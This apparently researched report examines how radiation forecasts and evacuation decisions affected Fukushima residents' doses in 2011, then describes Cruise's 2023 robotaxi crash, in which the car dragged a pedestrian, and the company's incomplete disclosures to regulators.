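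The main reason was that the emergency plan did not fit the situation. The NSC's estimates fell between the plan's thresholds of 10 mSv for staying indoors and 50 mSv for leaving, so the plan called for people in the worst areas to stay indoors. But the thresholds were designed for a fairly short release, after which people could go out again. They were a poor guide for people living on contaminated ground that would keep exposing them to radiation for months.

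On 1 April the NSC again gave falling dose rates as a reason for leaving the zones unchanged. The rates were falling, largely because radioactive iodine decays quickly. But a resident's total dose keeps rising as long as the rate is above zero, and the caesium in the soil would last for decades.

When the NSC took its back-calculated doses to the prime minister's office on 23 March, it also warned that the calculation rested on measurements from only three places, one of them in a different prefecture, and that preparing an evacuation might take a long time. Officials treated the possible delay as a reason not to expand the zone yet, though it was a good reason to start preparing at once.

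A week later the IAEA announced that a reading from Iitate exceeded its criterion for evacuation. One of nine soil measurements showed about 20 million Bq of iodine-131 per square metre, twice the IAEA's limit. The Japanese side relied on dose rates in the air over a wider area and thought one spot was a poor guide to conditions where people lived. That objection was reasonable, but the NSC's own estimates, based on air readings, were already above the threshold for staying indoors.

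From 31 March the emergency headquarters worked on a limit of 20 mSv in the first year, the rule that finally brought Iitate into a zone. The limit is the bottom of the 20 to 100 mSv range that the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends for emergencies. MEXT mapped the yearly doses from measurements and used SPEEDI to estimate doses for the days before measurements began. The NSC approved the plan on 10 April, the same day it was asked.

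Residents of Iitate received more radiation from their surroundings than people who had left the coast. *Current Status of the Fukushima Health Management Survey* gives external doses for the first four months, estimated from residents' own records of their movements. Nine out of ten people from Iitate received no more than 7 to 8 mSv, compared with 1 to 2 mSv for Namie and Minamisoma. A few people probably received more. Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Fukushima and Hiroshima* (2011) reports that experts tested 15 residents of Iitate and nearby Yamakiya and put six of them at 10 mSv or above, with the highest dose at 13.5 mSv.

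### Caesium in people who left early and late

Igarashi and colleagues looked for traces of what people had inhaled. They matched JAEA's whole-body caesium scans of 1,639 Namie residents, mostly taken between July and September 2011, with questionnaires about where each person had been in March. They then compared people who were outside the 20 km radius by 15:00 on 12 March with the 388 people, just under a quarter, who were not.

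The scans found caesium in about 20% of the adults who had left by 15:00 and in more than 60% of those who had not. The difference fits the path of the plume that drifted north over the coast after the venting and explosion at Unit 1 released it that afternoon. Igarashi and colleagues concluded that the much larger release of 15 March added relatively little to what Namie's residents inhaled, because most were far away by then.

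The doses were low. The highest adult dose from caesium was 0.72 mSv, less than a third of a year's natural background radiation. The highest dose in the study was 2.3 mSv, in a young child who had left early. The researchers suspected that results like this one came from food or contaminated clothing rather than the plume.

That suspicion points to a weakness in the method. An adult's body gets rid of half its caesium in about 100 days, so most of what people inhaled in March was gone by summer, and even small amounts in their food could have distorted the results. Kim, Igarashi and colleagues tested this by simulating the plumes and calculating how much caesium should have remained in 356 of the same residents. The simulation accounted for only 10 to 20% of the caesium measured in the scans. Either it underestimated the caesium in the air, or people took in much of their caesium later,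 or both.

The size of the inhaled doses is therefore uncertain, but the comparison between groups is more reliable. The groups ranked in the same order in the simulation as in the scans. People who left early for Tsushima had the least caesium, followed by those who left early for Minamisoma, those who left late for Tsushima and those who left late for Minamisoma. People who went north-west on 12 March therefore took in less caesium than those who went north.

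In a later study, *Relationship between the Residual Cesium Body Contents and Individual Behaviors*, Kim, Hashimoto and colleagues looked more closely at where 1,145 adults from Namie and three other towns had gone by the end of 15 March. Among those from Namie who were at least 25 km away by the afternoon of 12 March, scans found caesium in 18.8% overall, but in only 10.5% of those who had left the prefecture by the end of 15 March. Destination therefore made some difference. But people who went to the area that included the contaminated north-west fared slightly better than those who went to the middle of the prefecture, and doses in all these groups were mostly below 0.1 millisievert.

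### Thyroid doses by route

Iodine-131 matters more than caesium for children in the first days because it collects in the thyroid and can cause cancer there. It loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so it had decayed away before most of the scans began. Officials and researchers measured the thyroids of only about 1,200 children in time, so doses for everyone else have to be calculated.

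Ohba and colleagues used 896 questionnaires from people under 20 in seven municipalities. They divided 12 to 25 March into six-hour blocks, used a WSPEEDI reconstruction to find the iodine in the air at each person's location, and calculated how much that person would have inhaled. They halved the result to allow for shelter indoors, and reduced it again because Japanese people's thyroids absorb less iodine than the standard model assumes. The doses below are what a one-year-old would have received on each route out of Namie.

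| Movement | Share of sample | Median thyroid dose |
|---|---|---|
| Through Tsushima or Katsurao to distant areas, before the 12 March plume reached Namie | 55% | 0.3 mSv |
| To Minamisoma or Soma, meeting the plume on the evening of 12 March | 16% | 2.9 mSv |
| To Tsushima, and still there for the plume of 15 March | 7% | 5.9 mSv |
| In Namie or Odaka when the 12 March plume passed | 22% | 11 mSv in one group, 21 mSv in another |

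More than half of the sample went north-west but received almost no radiation because they kept going. The infants with the highest doses had been too close to the plant on 12 March.

The 12 March plume was also the main source of doses in Minamisoma. About 93% of the 63 young people sampled from Odaka were exposed to it, and the median infant dose there was 10 mSv. Only about four of them were also exposed to one of the plumes of 15 and 16 March, in Iitate, Tsushima or, to the south, Iwaki. Their median was 15 mSv, compared with 10 mSv for the largest group, which was exposed only to the first plume. Four people are too few to say much about the Iitate road, but nothing in these figures suggests that exposure along it was the main source of the city's doses.

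Ohba and colleagues report that their calculated doses agree with the few direct measurements to within a factor of two. But their method used coarse time steps, so it treated a family that left at 13:00 on 12 March as having breathed air with the average level of radioactivity for the whole afternoon.

Suzuki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2022), in *Estimation of Children's Thyroid Equivalent Doses in 16 Municipalities*, extended the work to 3,256 questionnaires and added iodine from tap water. With tap water included, the median dose for infants was higher in Iitate (7.6 mSv) than in Namie (2.6 mSv). But the worst-affected 5% of infants received at least 28.8 mSv in Namie, compared with 16.6 mSv in Iitate. Most Iitate families had stayed there while the plume passed and then drunk the tap water, whereas doses in Namie depended heavily on where each family had been.

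### The dose from the route and the dose from staying

Whether the route did harm depends on what the family would have done otherwise. Staying at home near the plant would have been far worse. At 15:00 on 12 March, an air monitor in Futaba, 3.2 km from the reactors, recorded 13,600 Bq of caesium-137 per cubic metre. In Minamisoma, 25 km to the north, the level peaked that night at about 575 Bq per cubic metre. Kim and colleagues concluded that evacuating considerably reduced how much radioactive material people inhaled.

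A fairer test of the route is to compare families who were in Tsushima on 15 March with families who had gone further. In the table, the dose to an infant's thyroid differs by 5.6 mSv between the two groups. Radiation-protection bodies count a thyroid dose as roughly a twenty-fifth of the same dose to the whole body, so this is equivalent to a whole-body dose of about 0.2 mSv, or five weeks of natural background radiation. Radiation from the ground would have added to this, depending on how long the family stayed.

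Kurihara's earlier modelling, in *Atmospheric Dispersion Simulations for Estimating Radiation Dose to the Public*, showed higher thyroid doses for evacuees who fled north-west. The newer simulation estimated much less iodine in the air around Tsushima, so that result is now less reliable. Kurihara also found that people in the areas evacuated late received almost all of their dose at home, before they left, and this finding has held up better. In Ohba and colleagues' sample from Iitate, the 24% who left before the plume arrived had a median infant inhalation dose of 0.2 mSv, while the groups who were still there had medians between 5 and 6 mSv.

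Namie could also have used iodine tablets to reduce thyroid doses, whichever route evacuees took. The town had 25,000 tablets but received no instructions from the government or the prefecture and did not use them.

### UNSCEAR's assessment

UNSCEAR's 2020 report, its latest full assessment, puts some thyroid doses higher than the Japanese studies do. The Ministry of the Environment's *UNSCEAR 2020/2021 Report (7/8)* gives median doses for people from Namie who did not leave immediately of 22 milligrays for adults and 41 for infants (for this kind of radiation, a milligray to the thyroid equals a millisievert). The infant figure is almost twice the highest group median in the table above, 21 mSv, partly because the table covers only iodine-131. Adding the other short-lived materials in the 12 March plume would raise the 21 mSv to about 33.

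According to the UN Information Service, UNSCEAR considers future health effects from the radiation, such as cancer, "unlikely to be discernible" even with these higher doses. This means there may be extra cases, but too few to stand out from the normal rate of disease.

Whether radiation from the accident caused thyroid cancer in children is disputed. The prefecture has screened about 300,000 young people with ultrasound. By June 2021 it had found 265 confirmed or suspected cancers, far more than expected from national cancer records. Screening everyone finds many small tumours that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, which could explain much of the excess. The prefecture's expert committee also pointed out that doses were much lower than at Chernobyl, that the cancers had appeared too soon for radiation to be a likely cause, and that detection rates did not differ significantly between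 regions.

*Relationship between Environmental Radiation and Radioactivity and Childhood Thyroid Cancer* disputes the last point, reporting that cancers were more common in municipalities with higher dose rates in the air, although the link with iodine-131 in the soil was weak. Comparisons between municipalities are unlikely to settle the question, because doses varied so much within each one. Median doses for groups of infants from Namie ranged from 0.3 to 21 mSv, depending on where their families were on a single afternoon.

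### Deaths from the evacuation

The evacuation caused many more deaths than anyone has been able to attribute to radiation. Local authorities in Fukushima Prefecture have certified more than 2,300 deaths as disaster-related, meaning that the disaster's aftermath caused or hastened them, usually by worsening an existing illness. The number has changed little in recent years. It includes people who had lost their homes to the earthquake or tsunami, so it overstates the deaths from the nuclear evacuation alone. Even so, the evacuation clearly did far more harm than a thyroid dose of a few millisieverts.

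Hospital patients and nursing-home residents were in the most danger. At least 60 of them, from facilities within 20 km of the plant, had died by the end of March 2011, according to the Japanese parliament's inquiry. Some had spent long hours on buses without medical staff. The patients had to leave quickly because they were close to the reactors, but they could have been given medical care during the evacuation.

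The case for evacuating was weaker in Minamisoma. Nursing homes there evacuated on 22 March, a week after the largest release, and sent 63.9% of their residents to Kanagawa Prefecture, about 250 km from the plant, according to *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher than the Radiation Risk?* Deaths among nursing-home residents rose sharply after moves like this. Radiation would have taken years or decades to cause cancer, so it mattered less to people in their eighties than losing the staff who knew how to feed and treat them.

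Healthier evacuees faced other hardships. In spring 2012 the parliamentary inquiry sent questionnaires to 21,000 households from the evacuation zones, and 10,633 replied. Many had first moved to places that the government later evacuated too, and most had moved at least four more times after their first evacuation (World Nuclear News, *Fukushima evacuees failed by information flow*, 2012). Some had left without spare clothes or their medical records because nobody had told them that the emergency was nuclear or that they might be away for a long time.

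Staying put was unsafe for some people, even where radiation was low. The nursing homes in Minamisoma could have waited until local hospitals were admitting patients again, as many were by 20 June. But they would have needed food, fuel and staff for three months, while fewer and fewer trucks were coming within 30 km of the plant.

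## Would earlier publication have changed the outcome?

Two official inquiries disagreed about whether the SPEEDI maps could have protected evacuees. The government's inquiry thought the maps could have helped residents decide when to leave and which way to go. Parliament's inquiry, the Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC), thought they were too unreliable for planning an evacuation. Measurements that became known later suggest that the maps were good enough for some decisions people faced that March but would have been misleading for others.

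### What the two inquiries concluded

The Investigation Committee's *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, the last chapter of the government inquiry's final report, argues that the unit-release maps would have left towns and residents room "to select a more appropriate timing or direction to evacuate". The committee also worked out what advice the maps would have supported after three of the orders:

- After the 05:44 order on 12 March, residents could have left during the morning, while the forecast direction was out to sea. Those south of the plant needed to be careful from 13:00.
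- After the 18:25 order that day, it was better to wait until later in the evening. The forecast direction was north until 20:00 and then mostly out to sea.
- After the 11:00 order on 15 March, people should have stayed indoors until the forecast plume was clear of their route, for example after 07:00 the next morning.

NAIIC concluded that without release data the maps were "not accurate or reliable enough to use in delineating evacuation zones". It wanted better radiation monitoring instead. The summary in its full Japanese report, *東京電力福島原子力発電所事故調査委員会 報告書*, says that people fled to places with high radiation because nobody had given them monitoring readings. That passage does not mention forecasts.

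NAIIC criticised the government for pursuing accuracy "at the expense of quickly getting the information to those who needed it". It also thought the public had misunderstood the map of doses published on 23 March. The NSC had only just calculated it from measurements, but many people believed the government had been holding it since the start of the accident.

The two inquiries largely judged the maps for different uses. To draw the edge of an evacuation zone, officials need to know the plume's path to within a few kilometres, as well as the doses. A family choosing a road needs much less detail. So both inquiries could be right, NAIIC about zones and the government committee about roads, as long as the forecast direction was accurate enough.

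### How accurate the forecasts were

Chino compared the hourly maps with readings from monitoring posts around the plant. Chino's employer, JAEA, developed SPEEDI, so the test was not independent, but others can check it because Fukushima Prefecture published the readings in September 2012.

| Time of high reading | Monitoring post | Dose rate | Hourly forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March, 15:00 | Kamihatori, 5.6 km north-west | 1,590 μSv/h | 1 to 2 hours late |
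| 12 March, 17:00 | Shinzan, 3.9 km north-north-west | 904 μSv/h | Almost exactly right |
| 15 March, 13:00 | Yamada, 4.1 km west-north-west | 232 μSv/h | About 2 hours late |
| 15 March, 21:00 | Namie, 8.6 km north-north-west | 32.1 μSv/h | Almost exactly right |
| 16 March, 00:00 | Yamada | 1,020 μSv/h | 2 to 3 hours late |

All these posts are within 10 km of the plant, so the table is little evidence about places as far away as Tsushima and Iitate. The special full-day runs are more relevant to them. Chino found that these runs matched the measurements better than the hourly maps did, because a plume that arrives two hours late still leaves its material in roughly the same place.

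Yamazawa, working at Nagoya University, outside the agency, reached a similar view in *Roles and Limitations of Atmospheric Dispersion Calculations*. The paper estimates errors of up to 45 degrees in a plume's direction and a few hours in its arrival time. Concentration falls steeply at the edge of a plume, so even a small error in its position can make the figure for a particular village badly wrong. When researchers tested the worldwide version of SPEEDI on the Chernobyl accident, it came within a factor of five of the measured fallout at only about 65% of locations. Rain is especially hard to account for, and it did most of the damage on 15 March.

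At 30 km from the plant, a 45-degree error in direction puts the forecast plume about 23 km from its true position. A forecast that rough cannot be used to distinguish Tsushima from Iitate, which supports NAIIC's view that SPEEDI could not have set the boundary of a zone. But it is accurate enough to justify warning people not to spend the night north-west of the plant. Yamazawa thinks forecasters could have given that warning about half a day ahead on both 12 and 15 March.

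The forecasts failed on the mornings of 12 and 13 March. The air was almost still, and small leaks near the ground spread in several directions. On 12 March the hourly maps showed all the radioactive material going out to sea. But Yamazawa, Kimura and colleagues report in *Sheltering or Evacuation?* (2016) that between 08:00 and 09:00 that day, monitoring cars found raised dose rates to the north and north-west, with a maximum of 15 μSv/h at a point 8 km away.

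Four hours at that rate gives a dose of 0.06 mSv, so the error did little harm. But it weakens the government committee's claim that people could have left safely that morning even during a release. If a containment had failed in the still air, residents who trusted the map might have waited in traffic inside the plume.

### Whether a forecast would have reached anyone

Publishing a map would not have been enough. According to NAIIC's Japanese report, only about 20% of residents in the towns next to the plant knew of the accident when the government ordered the 3 km evacuation. Most people within 10 km found out around the time of the next morning's order. A warning would have had to go out on television or radio, as the evacuation orders effectively had.

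Forecasts published earlier would also have needed an explanation. The Science Council of Japan's *より強靭な原子力災害対策に向けたアカデミアからの提案* (2023) examined the forecasts that Fukushima Prefecture received by email. The council could not tell from the emails why officials were supposed to use the forecasts, for which areas or how. It strongly favours forecasting, but it concluded that these emails were practically useless to their recipients.

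The fair comparison is therefore with a short bulletin such as "material released this afternoon is likely to travel north-west".

### Going to Tsushima on 12 March

When Namie told its residents to leave on the morning of 12 March, the hourly maps showed the plume going out to sea. But according to Yamazawa, calculations covering the whole day were available before dawn or during the morning, and they showed the plume moving north-west in the afternoon. A mayor who had seen them would have had good reason not to send residents to Tsushima, which lies in that direction.

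Avoiding the route through Tsushima or Katsurao would probably have been a mistake. The obvious alternative was Minamisoma, to the north, where the plume arrived in the evening. In Ohba and colleagues' sample, infants who were there when it arrived had a median thyroid dose about ten times that of infants who passed early through Tsushima or Katsurao. Driving south would have meant passing close to the reactors.

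The forecasts would have been more useful for timing. NISA asked for a special run before operators vented Unit 1, and had the result by 13:42. Chino found that this forecast correctly showed radiation rising towards Kamihatori, where the dose rate peaked at 15:00. A warning at 13:42 would have given people near the plant about an hour, which was enough to get indoors but perhaps not to get away, because the drive to Tsushima was taking several hours.

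NISA ordered another forecast after the explosion at 15:36 and had it by 16:49. Dose rates rose towards Namie at about 17:00, so this forecast came too late for anyone still there. But dose rates towards Minamisoma did not rise until between 19:00 and 20:00, so the city had at least two hours to tell residents, and evacuees who had just arrived from Namie, to go inside and close the windows.

Monitoring could not have given Minamisoma that much notice. Staff at the prefecture's office in the city started measuring just after 17:00 and recorded a rise of 20 μSv/h at 21:00, when the plume had already arrived.

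### Staying in Tsushima until 15 March

Publishing the hourly maps would not have persuaded anyone to leave Tsushima on 13 or 14 March, because for most of that time they showed the plume going out to sea. The first useful forecasts reached the Off-site Centre at 02:32 and NISA at 06:51 on 15 March. Broadcasting the earlier one promptly would have given people in Tsushima at least eight hours to leave before the plume arrived that afternoon.

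But Namie's mayor decided that same morning, without a forecast, to move everyone to Nihonmatsu. A forecast would mainly have added a deadline to leave by early afternoon. It could have helped the few families still there when the plume came, and spared their children most of the thyroid dose that Ohba and colleagues calculated.

Anyone who missed the deadline faced a harder choice. The government committee's advice for 15 March was to stay indoors until the next morning, but in Tsushima this could have increased the dose from the ground. If the dose rate outside was 330 μSv/h, the reading from elsewhere in Namie that night, and a building halved it, twelve hours indoors would give about 2 mSv, compared with about 0.3 mSv for an hour's drive out. This comparison leaves out the dose from breathing in the plume, and a car gives less protection from that than a building does. The best advice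 depended on where the rain was falling, which the forecasts could not reliably show.

Towns could also have used a forecast to decide when to hand out iodine tablets. Around midnight on 14 March, the inland town of Miharu decided to distribute tablets because it expected residents to be exposed, and it announced this over loudspeakers at about 13:00 on 15 March. According to the Investigation Committee, 95% of residents received them. That evening a prefectural official told the town to stop and to collect the tablets because no national instruction had come. Miharu refused, and the committee declined to fault it for acting alone.

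With a forecast, Namie could have told families in Tsushima to take the town's unused iodine tablets early in the afternoon of 15 March, at about the right time to protect the thyroid.

### Taking the road through Iitate

NISA had a forecast that the plume would move north-west four hours before residents of Haramachi, the central ward of Minamisoma, were ordered to stay indoors. From 13:00 the hourly maps also showed the plume moving north-west. The maps did not extend as far as Iitate, so a family looking at one would have seen the plume leaving the map roughly in the direction they planned to drive.

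They could instead have left that morning, taken the coast road to Sendai if it was passable, or waited in Haramachi until 16 March. Waiting was probably safest for most people, because the forecast plume was passing west of the city. The government committee's advice therefore suited Haramachi much better than Tsushima. According to Yamazawa, the plume then stayed mainly over the sea until 19 March, so families who waited would have had several days to leave.

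Earlier publication would have done little for people who drove straight through. Waiting until the next day would have kept them from breathing in the plume, but they would still have driven across contaminated ground. People who stopped in Iitate, as the Hayashis did, had more to gain, because a warning about the north-west might have led them to keep driving.

Iitate's residents could have benefited most from earlier publication, but they did not need a forecast. Hiroshi Kanno, the villager who demanded an evacuation on 16 March, told Asahi Shimbun that the delay had caused exposure "that could have been avoided", and he blamed the government for hiding SPEEDI data. But by 16 March the radioactive material was already on the ground, and instruments were a better guide to it than any forecast. The government had high readings within days, so the lack of a forecast does not explain the long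 delay that followed.

### The turn to measured triggers

Japan replaced NISA and the NSC in 2012 with an independent regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which sided with NAIIC. Its guidelines tell people within about 5 km of a plant to leave when conditions at the reactor become serious enough, before any release. People between 5 and 30 km first stay indoors. After that, measured dose rates decide what happens, as Yamazawa and colleagues describe:

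- 500 μSv/h triggers evacuation.
- 20 μSv/h triggers temporary relocation, which is less urgent.
- 0.5 μSv/h triggers testing of food and drinking water.

At first the regulator kept forecasts as reference material. On 8 October 2014 it decided not to use SPEEDI results in decisions about evacuation or relocation, because nobody can know in advance when a reactor will release material or how much, and weather forecasts are uncertain. On 16 March 2016 it added that dispersion calculations were unreliable, and that telling evacuees which direction to go could confuse them and increase their exposure.

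In later slides, Yamazawa traces the judgement that forecasts are unreliable to the small leak that SPEEDI missed on the morning of 12 March. That failure is weak evidence against using forecasts at all, since the maps did much better with the larger releases that afternoon and on 15 March. The regulator's worry about confusion is harder to dismiss, because a warning about the north-west on 12 March could easily have sent people from Namie to Minamisoma, where doses were higher.

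The new triggers would have helped Iitate, where the American survey map showed dose rates more than six times the level for relocation. Under these triggers, residents should have left weeks earlier than they did. The triggers would have helped Tsushima less, because the reading of 330 μSv/h from Namie on the night of 15 March is below the evacuation trigger. People there would have stayed indoors that night and moved later. By the time an instrument shows a high reading, people nearby may already be breathing in the plume.

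In *Risk Communication for Radiation Hazards*, a chapter of a ten-year review of the accident, Sekiya objects that the rule asks residents to stay where they are while the dose rate climbs towards 500 μSv/h. Many may refuse, as many did in Minamisoma in 2011. Sekiya adds that the regulator does not review evacuation plans when it approves a reactor. The regulator's reference accident releases 100 trillion Bq of caesium-137, whereas Fukushima released about 15,000 trillion.

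### Objections from meteorologists and prefectures

The Meteorological Society of Japan called for dispersion forecasts in 2012, and again after the regulator's decision in 2014. Its president, Toshiki Iwasaki, argued in *Sheltering or Evacuation?* that measurements give no advance warning, can miss contamination between monitoring posts and may stop in a large disaster. Iwasaki (2013) had also argued that a 30 km zone is too small because rain can bring down radioactive material much further away.

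The society wants forecasts to show relative danger, with separate warnings for contaminated air and contaminated rain. It says a calculation with an assumed release may cause false alarms but "will never fail to issue an alarm". That claim is too strong, because assuming a release guards against missing one at the plant but not against errors in the wind forecast, which was wrong on the morning of 12 March.

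The 2011 tsunami washed away four of the 23 measuring stations around the plant, but the other 19 kept recording, most of them until their generators ran out of fuel around 15 March. Officials could not see these readings because the data lines were down, and learned only later that the readings existed. According to the Science Council, 36 stations within 30 km can now send data by cable, mobile network and satellite. An earthquake could still cut the cable and mobile links, and other emergency traffic could overload the satellite link.

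Prefectures with nuclear plants also wanted to keep the option of using forecasts, and the National Governors' Association asked the government to allow it. Ministries agreed at a meeting in July 2017 that prefectures could decide for themselves whether to use dispersion calculations as reference information, and would be responsible for that decision. Power companies would supply the calculations on request. But the government had removed the prefectures' SPEEDI terminals in the 2015 financial year, and few prefectures have the money or the specialists to run such a system themselves.

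In 2023 the Science Council called for the regulator to bring forecasts back alongside monitoring. It cited comparisons of several models that simulated the Fukushima plumes. The models typically predicted a plume's direction to within 22.5 degrees and its arrival time to within two or three hours. When researchers combined the models and used three-hour periods, a plume arrived in no more than 0.5% of the cases where the forecast had ruled one out. However, the models used a release that researchers had reconstructed afterwards. During an accident officials would have to guess the release's size and timing, so the results support using forecasts for direction more than for dose.

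The Nuclear Regulation Authority has continued to develop the policy of sheltering indoors. In March 2025 one of its teams completed *原子力災害時の屋内退避の運用に関する検討チーム会合報告書* (2025), a report on how sheltering should work in practice, including when a natural disaster coincides with a nuclear accident.

In 2021 the Fukushima District Court rejected damages claims by parents and children who argued, among other things, that the state and the prefecture had acted unlawfully by not releasing SPEEDI forecasts. The case depended on what the law required of officials, so the ruling does not settle whether a broadcast on the morning of 15 March would have got the last families out of Tsushima in time.

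## Cruise's incomplete account of a robotaxi crash in 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) while trying to pull over. By the next morning, Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging and understood what it meant, unlike the Japanese officials in March 2011, who did not know how to use the radiation forecasts they held. The state officials who controlled Cruise's permits did not find out about the dragging for days.

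The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the fullest account, which Cruise (2024) commissioned and then filed with a California regulator. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Cruise attached an engineering analysis by the consultancy Exponent.

### Two impacts and a second movement

At about 21:29 a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the light and threw her into the next lane. Just over a second after she came off the Nissan, the Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). The Nissan's driver fled. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver in the Cruise car's position would probably have hit her too.

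But the car then stopped for less than a tenth of a second and moved off again, which a human driver would not have done. Just before the impact, the sensors its collision software relied on could detect only the woman's raised leg, and the software wrongly placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The car was programmed to pull over after a side impact rather than make an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong. The car reached 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. It stopped for good only when one wheel's rotation no longer matched the others and the software treated this as a fault.

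The dragging mattered more to a regulator than the first impact did, because it came from a defect that any car in the fleet might have. The first impact was mostly evidence about the Nissan's driver.

### What Cruise knew by the next morning

A contractor at the scene saw blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped. Photographs from the scene were in Cruise's incident database by 02:23. The car's full video, 45 seconds from nine cameras, was ready at 02:14, but the system did not alert anyone until 06:28, when the rest of the car's data had finished uploading.

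By then, Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, had worked out from other data what had happened. At 03:45 he posted his findings in a chat channel with 77 employees. More than 100 people attended a crisis meeting at 06:00 where the dragging was discussed, and the senior leadership, including the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, discussed it again at 06:45.

Jeff Bleich, Cruise's chief legal officer, said he still didn't know when he met with the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) at 11:30.

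### What Cruise told the press and the regulators

The DMV issued permits for the cars, the California Public Utilities Commission regulated the passenger service, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) could investigate defects nationwide.

| Audience | What Cruise told or showed them on 3 October | When they received the full video |
|---|---|---|
| Press | That the car stopped immediately after the impact; a video that left out the dragging | Not on 3 October; Cruise described the dragging publicly on 24 October |
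| NHTSA | A video call in which the dragging did not play; a written report that omitted it | 3 October, 13:40 |
| DMV | A video that may or may not have shown the dragging; no mention of it | 13 October |
| Utilities commission | A phone call with no mention of the dragging | 19 October |
| San Francisco police, fire and transport officials | The full video, several times | Shown on 3 October, at a 15:30 meeting |

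Cruise's dealings with the press are the clearest example of withholding. Early news stories blamed the Cruise car alone, and the company was desperate to correct them. At 00:16 its communications staff drafted a statement for reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", not yet knowing that this was false. They knew after the 06:45 meeting, but the leadership decided to keep the statement, and staff went on giving it to reporters into the afternoon. An employee described the leadership's view as "not sharing unless we're backed into a corner". When a Forbes reporter asked two days later whether the car had dragged the woman, Cruise chose not to answer. Forbes published the claim on 6 October, attributing it to a local politician.

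Cruise planned to play the full video for NHTSA and wait for questions. Before the call, Cruise's deputy general counsel described the car's second movement as the "biggest issue candidly". But Wood's home internet connection kept failing, and at least two people on the call remembered that he paused the video after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise told the regulators what they had missed.

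Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon. About an hour later it filed a written report that left out the dragging, although the form called for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging had drafted the report, and none of the colleagues he asked to approve it raised the omission. In a second report, on 10 October, Cruise stated that there were no updates. It included the dragging in a report on 3 November, after General Motors pressed it to do so.

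Accounts still differ on how much of the video the DMV saw. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees who could remember said that Wood played the full version, with interruptions, but one agreed with the DMV. A forensic check of Wood's computer could not determine which account was correct. Cruise accepts that nobody verbally told the DMV about the dragging.

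The department learned of the movement from another government agency, and on 10 October it asked Cruise for the complete footage. Three days later, Cruise showed officials a nine-minute video that left out footage from the low front cameras, which had captured the movement best. The officials objected, and Cruise uploaded the requested footage that day.

The utilities commission waited longest for a full account. Cruise's representative said he had offered to show the commission's analyst the video on 3 October. Internal messages from before the dispute support him, but the analyst swore that he had made no such offer. Cruise's written answer on 19 October said that the car had pulled over but did not mention that a woman was underneath it.

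### The suspension, the penalties and the end of the robotaxis

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and for driverless testing. It said it suspended the commercial permit because the cars were not safe for the public and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date for the suspensions. Cruise could still test in California with a human at the wheel. By 27 October Cruise had paused driverless operations in every city, and in early November it recalled 950 driving systems to install software that would have kept the car still on 2 October.

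The company lost much of its senior leadership and cut 24% of its staff that December. The financial penalties were small by comparison:

- In January 2024 Cruise offered $75,000 to settle the utilities commission's case.
- In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. Under the NHTSA consent order, Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports and amended four that lacked necessary details. The order ran for two years, with quarterly meetings and an option for a third year, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter.
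- In November 2024 it agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and three years of obligations, including a safety compliance programme, in return for prosecutors deferring a charge of providing a false record.

In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business and moved the technical work into its own driver-assistance programme.

### Did Cruise mean to mislead?

Cruise said in its defence that it had tried to show everyone the full video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel largely accepted this, finding that the evidence "does not establish" an intention to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. It argued that a company trying to hide the dragging from the DMV was unlikely to have sent the video to NHTSA the same day, or played it for city officials up to six times.

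The meeting with the city officials is good evidence for the defence. The video played properly, a fire department official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again, and Cruise said yes. Waiting for questions could therefore work if officials could see the video. The defence does not explain why Cruise stayed silent when it knew the video had failed. A Cruise lawyer who had been on the NHTSA call wrote afterwards that the video had cut out before the car moved again. Other employees recalled that colleagues, one of whom said "we dodged a bullet", were relieved that the DMV had not noticed.

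The criminal settlement is harder to reconcile with the law firm's finding. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence the investigation". Neither source is neutral. Cruise and General Motors were paying the law firm, and a company may accept a charge it disputes to avoid a trial. Most likely, on the morning of 3 October Cruise had no plan to hide the dragging from regulators, but by the afternoon several people realized that the regulators might have missed it and did nothing about it.

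Luu, an outside commentator who summarized the law firm's report, thinks such conduct is normal at technology companies and that most large ones would probably have been less open. If so, Cruise was unusual mainly because a regulator could take its product off the road in a day.

### Three weeks on the road

More than 100 people at Cruise had the information, but the DMV, the main body deciding whether the cars should keep running, did not. With the full facts, it could have suspended the permits at once, restricted the service, or demanded a software fix first. There was still time to act for as long as the cars were driving with the defect. It was already too late for the injured woman, since the car came to its final stop less than nine seconds after hitting her.

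The cars could legally operate for the 21 days between the DMV meeting and the suspension. The DMV apparently did not know about the dragging for up to seven of those days, and it waited ten days for the footage. It then took another 11 days to act. If it had seen the full video on 3 October and taken as long to decide, it would have suspended Cruise on 14 October. Cruise's silence therefore probably delayed the suspension by about ten of the 21 days. NHTSA received the full video less than three hours after its call, and on 16 October it opened an investigation into this crash and three other incidents involving pedestrians.

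Neither the law firm nor the agencies report that a Cruise car hurt anyone else in those three weeks. On 27 October Cruise told NHTSA that its decision to pause was "not related to any new on-road incidents", though this is the company's own claim.

A rough calculation suggests that this was the likely outcome. By Cruise's count, the crash was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. Suppose that its cars in California were driving 30,000 miles a day:

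30,000 miles × 10 days ÷ 5,000,000 miles per injury = 0.06

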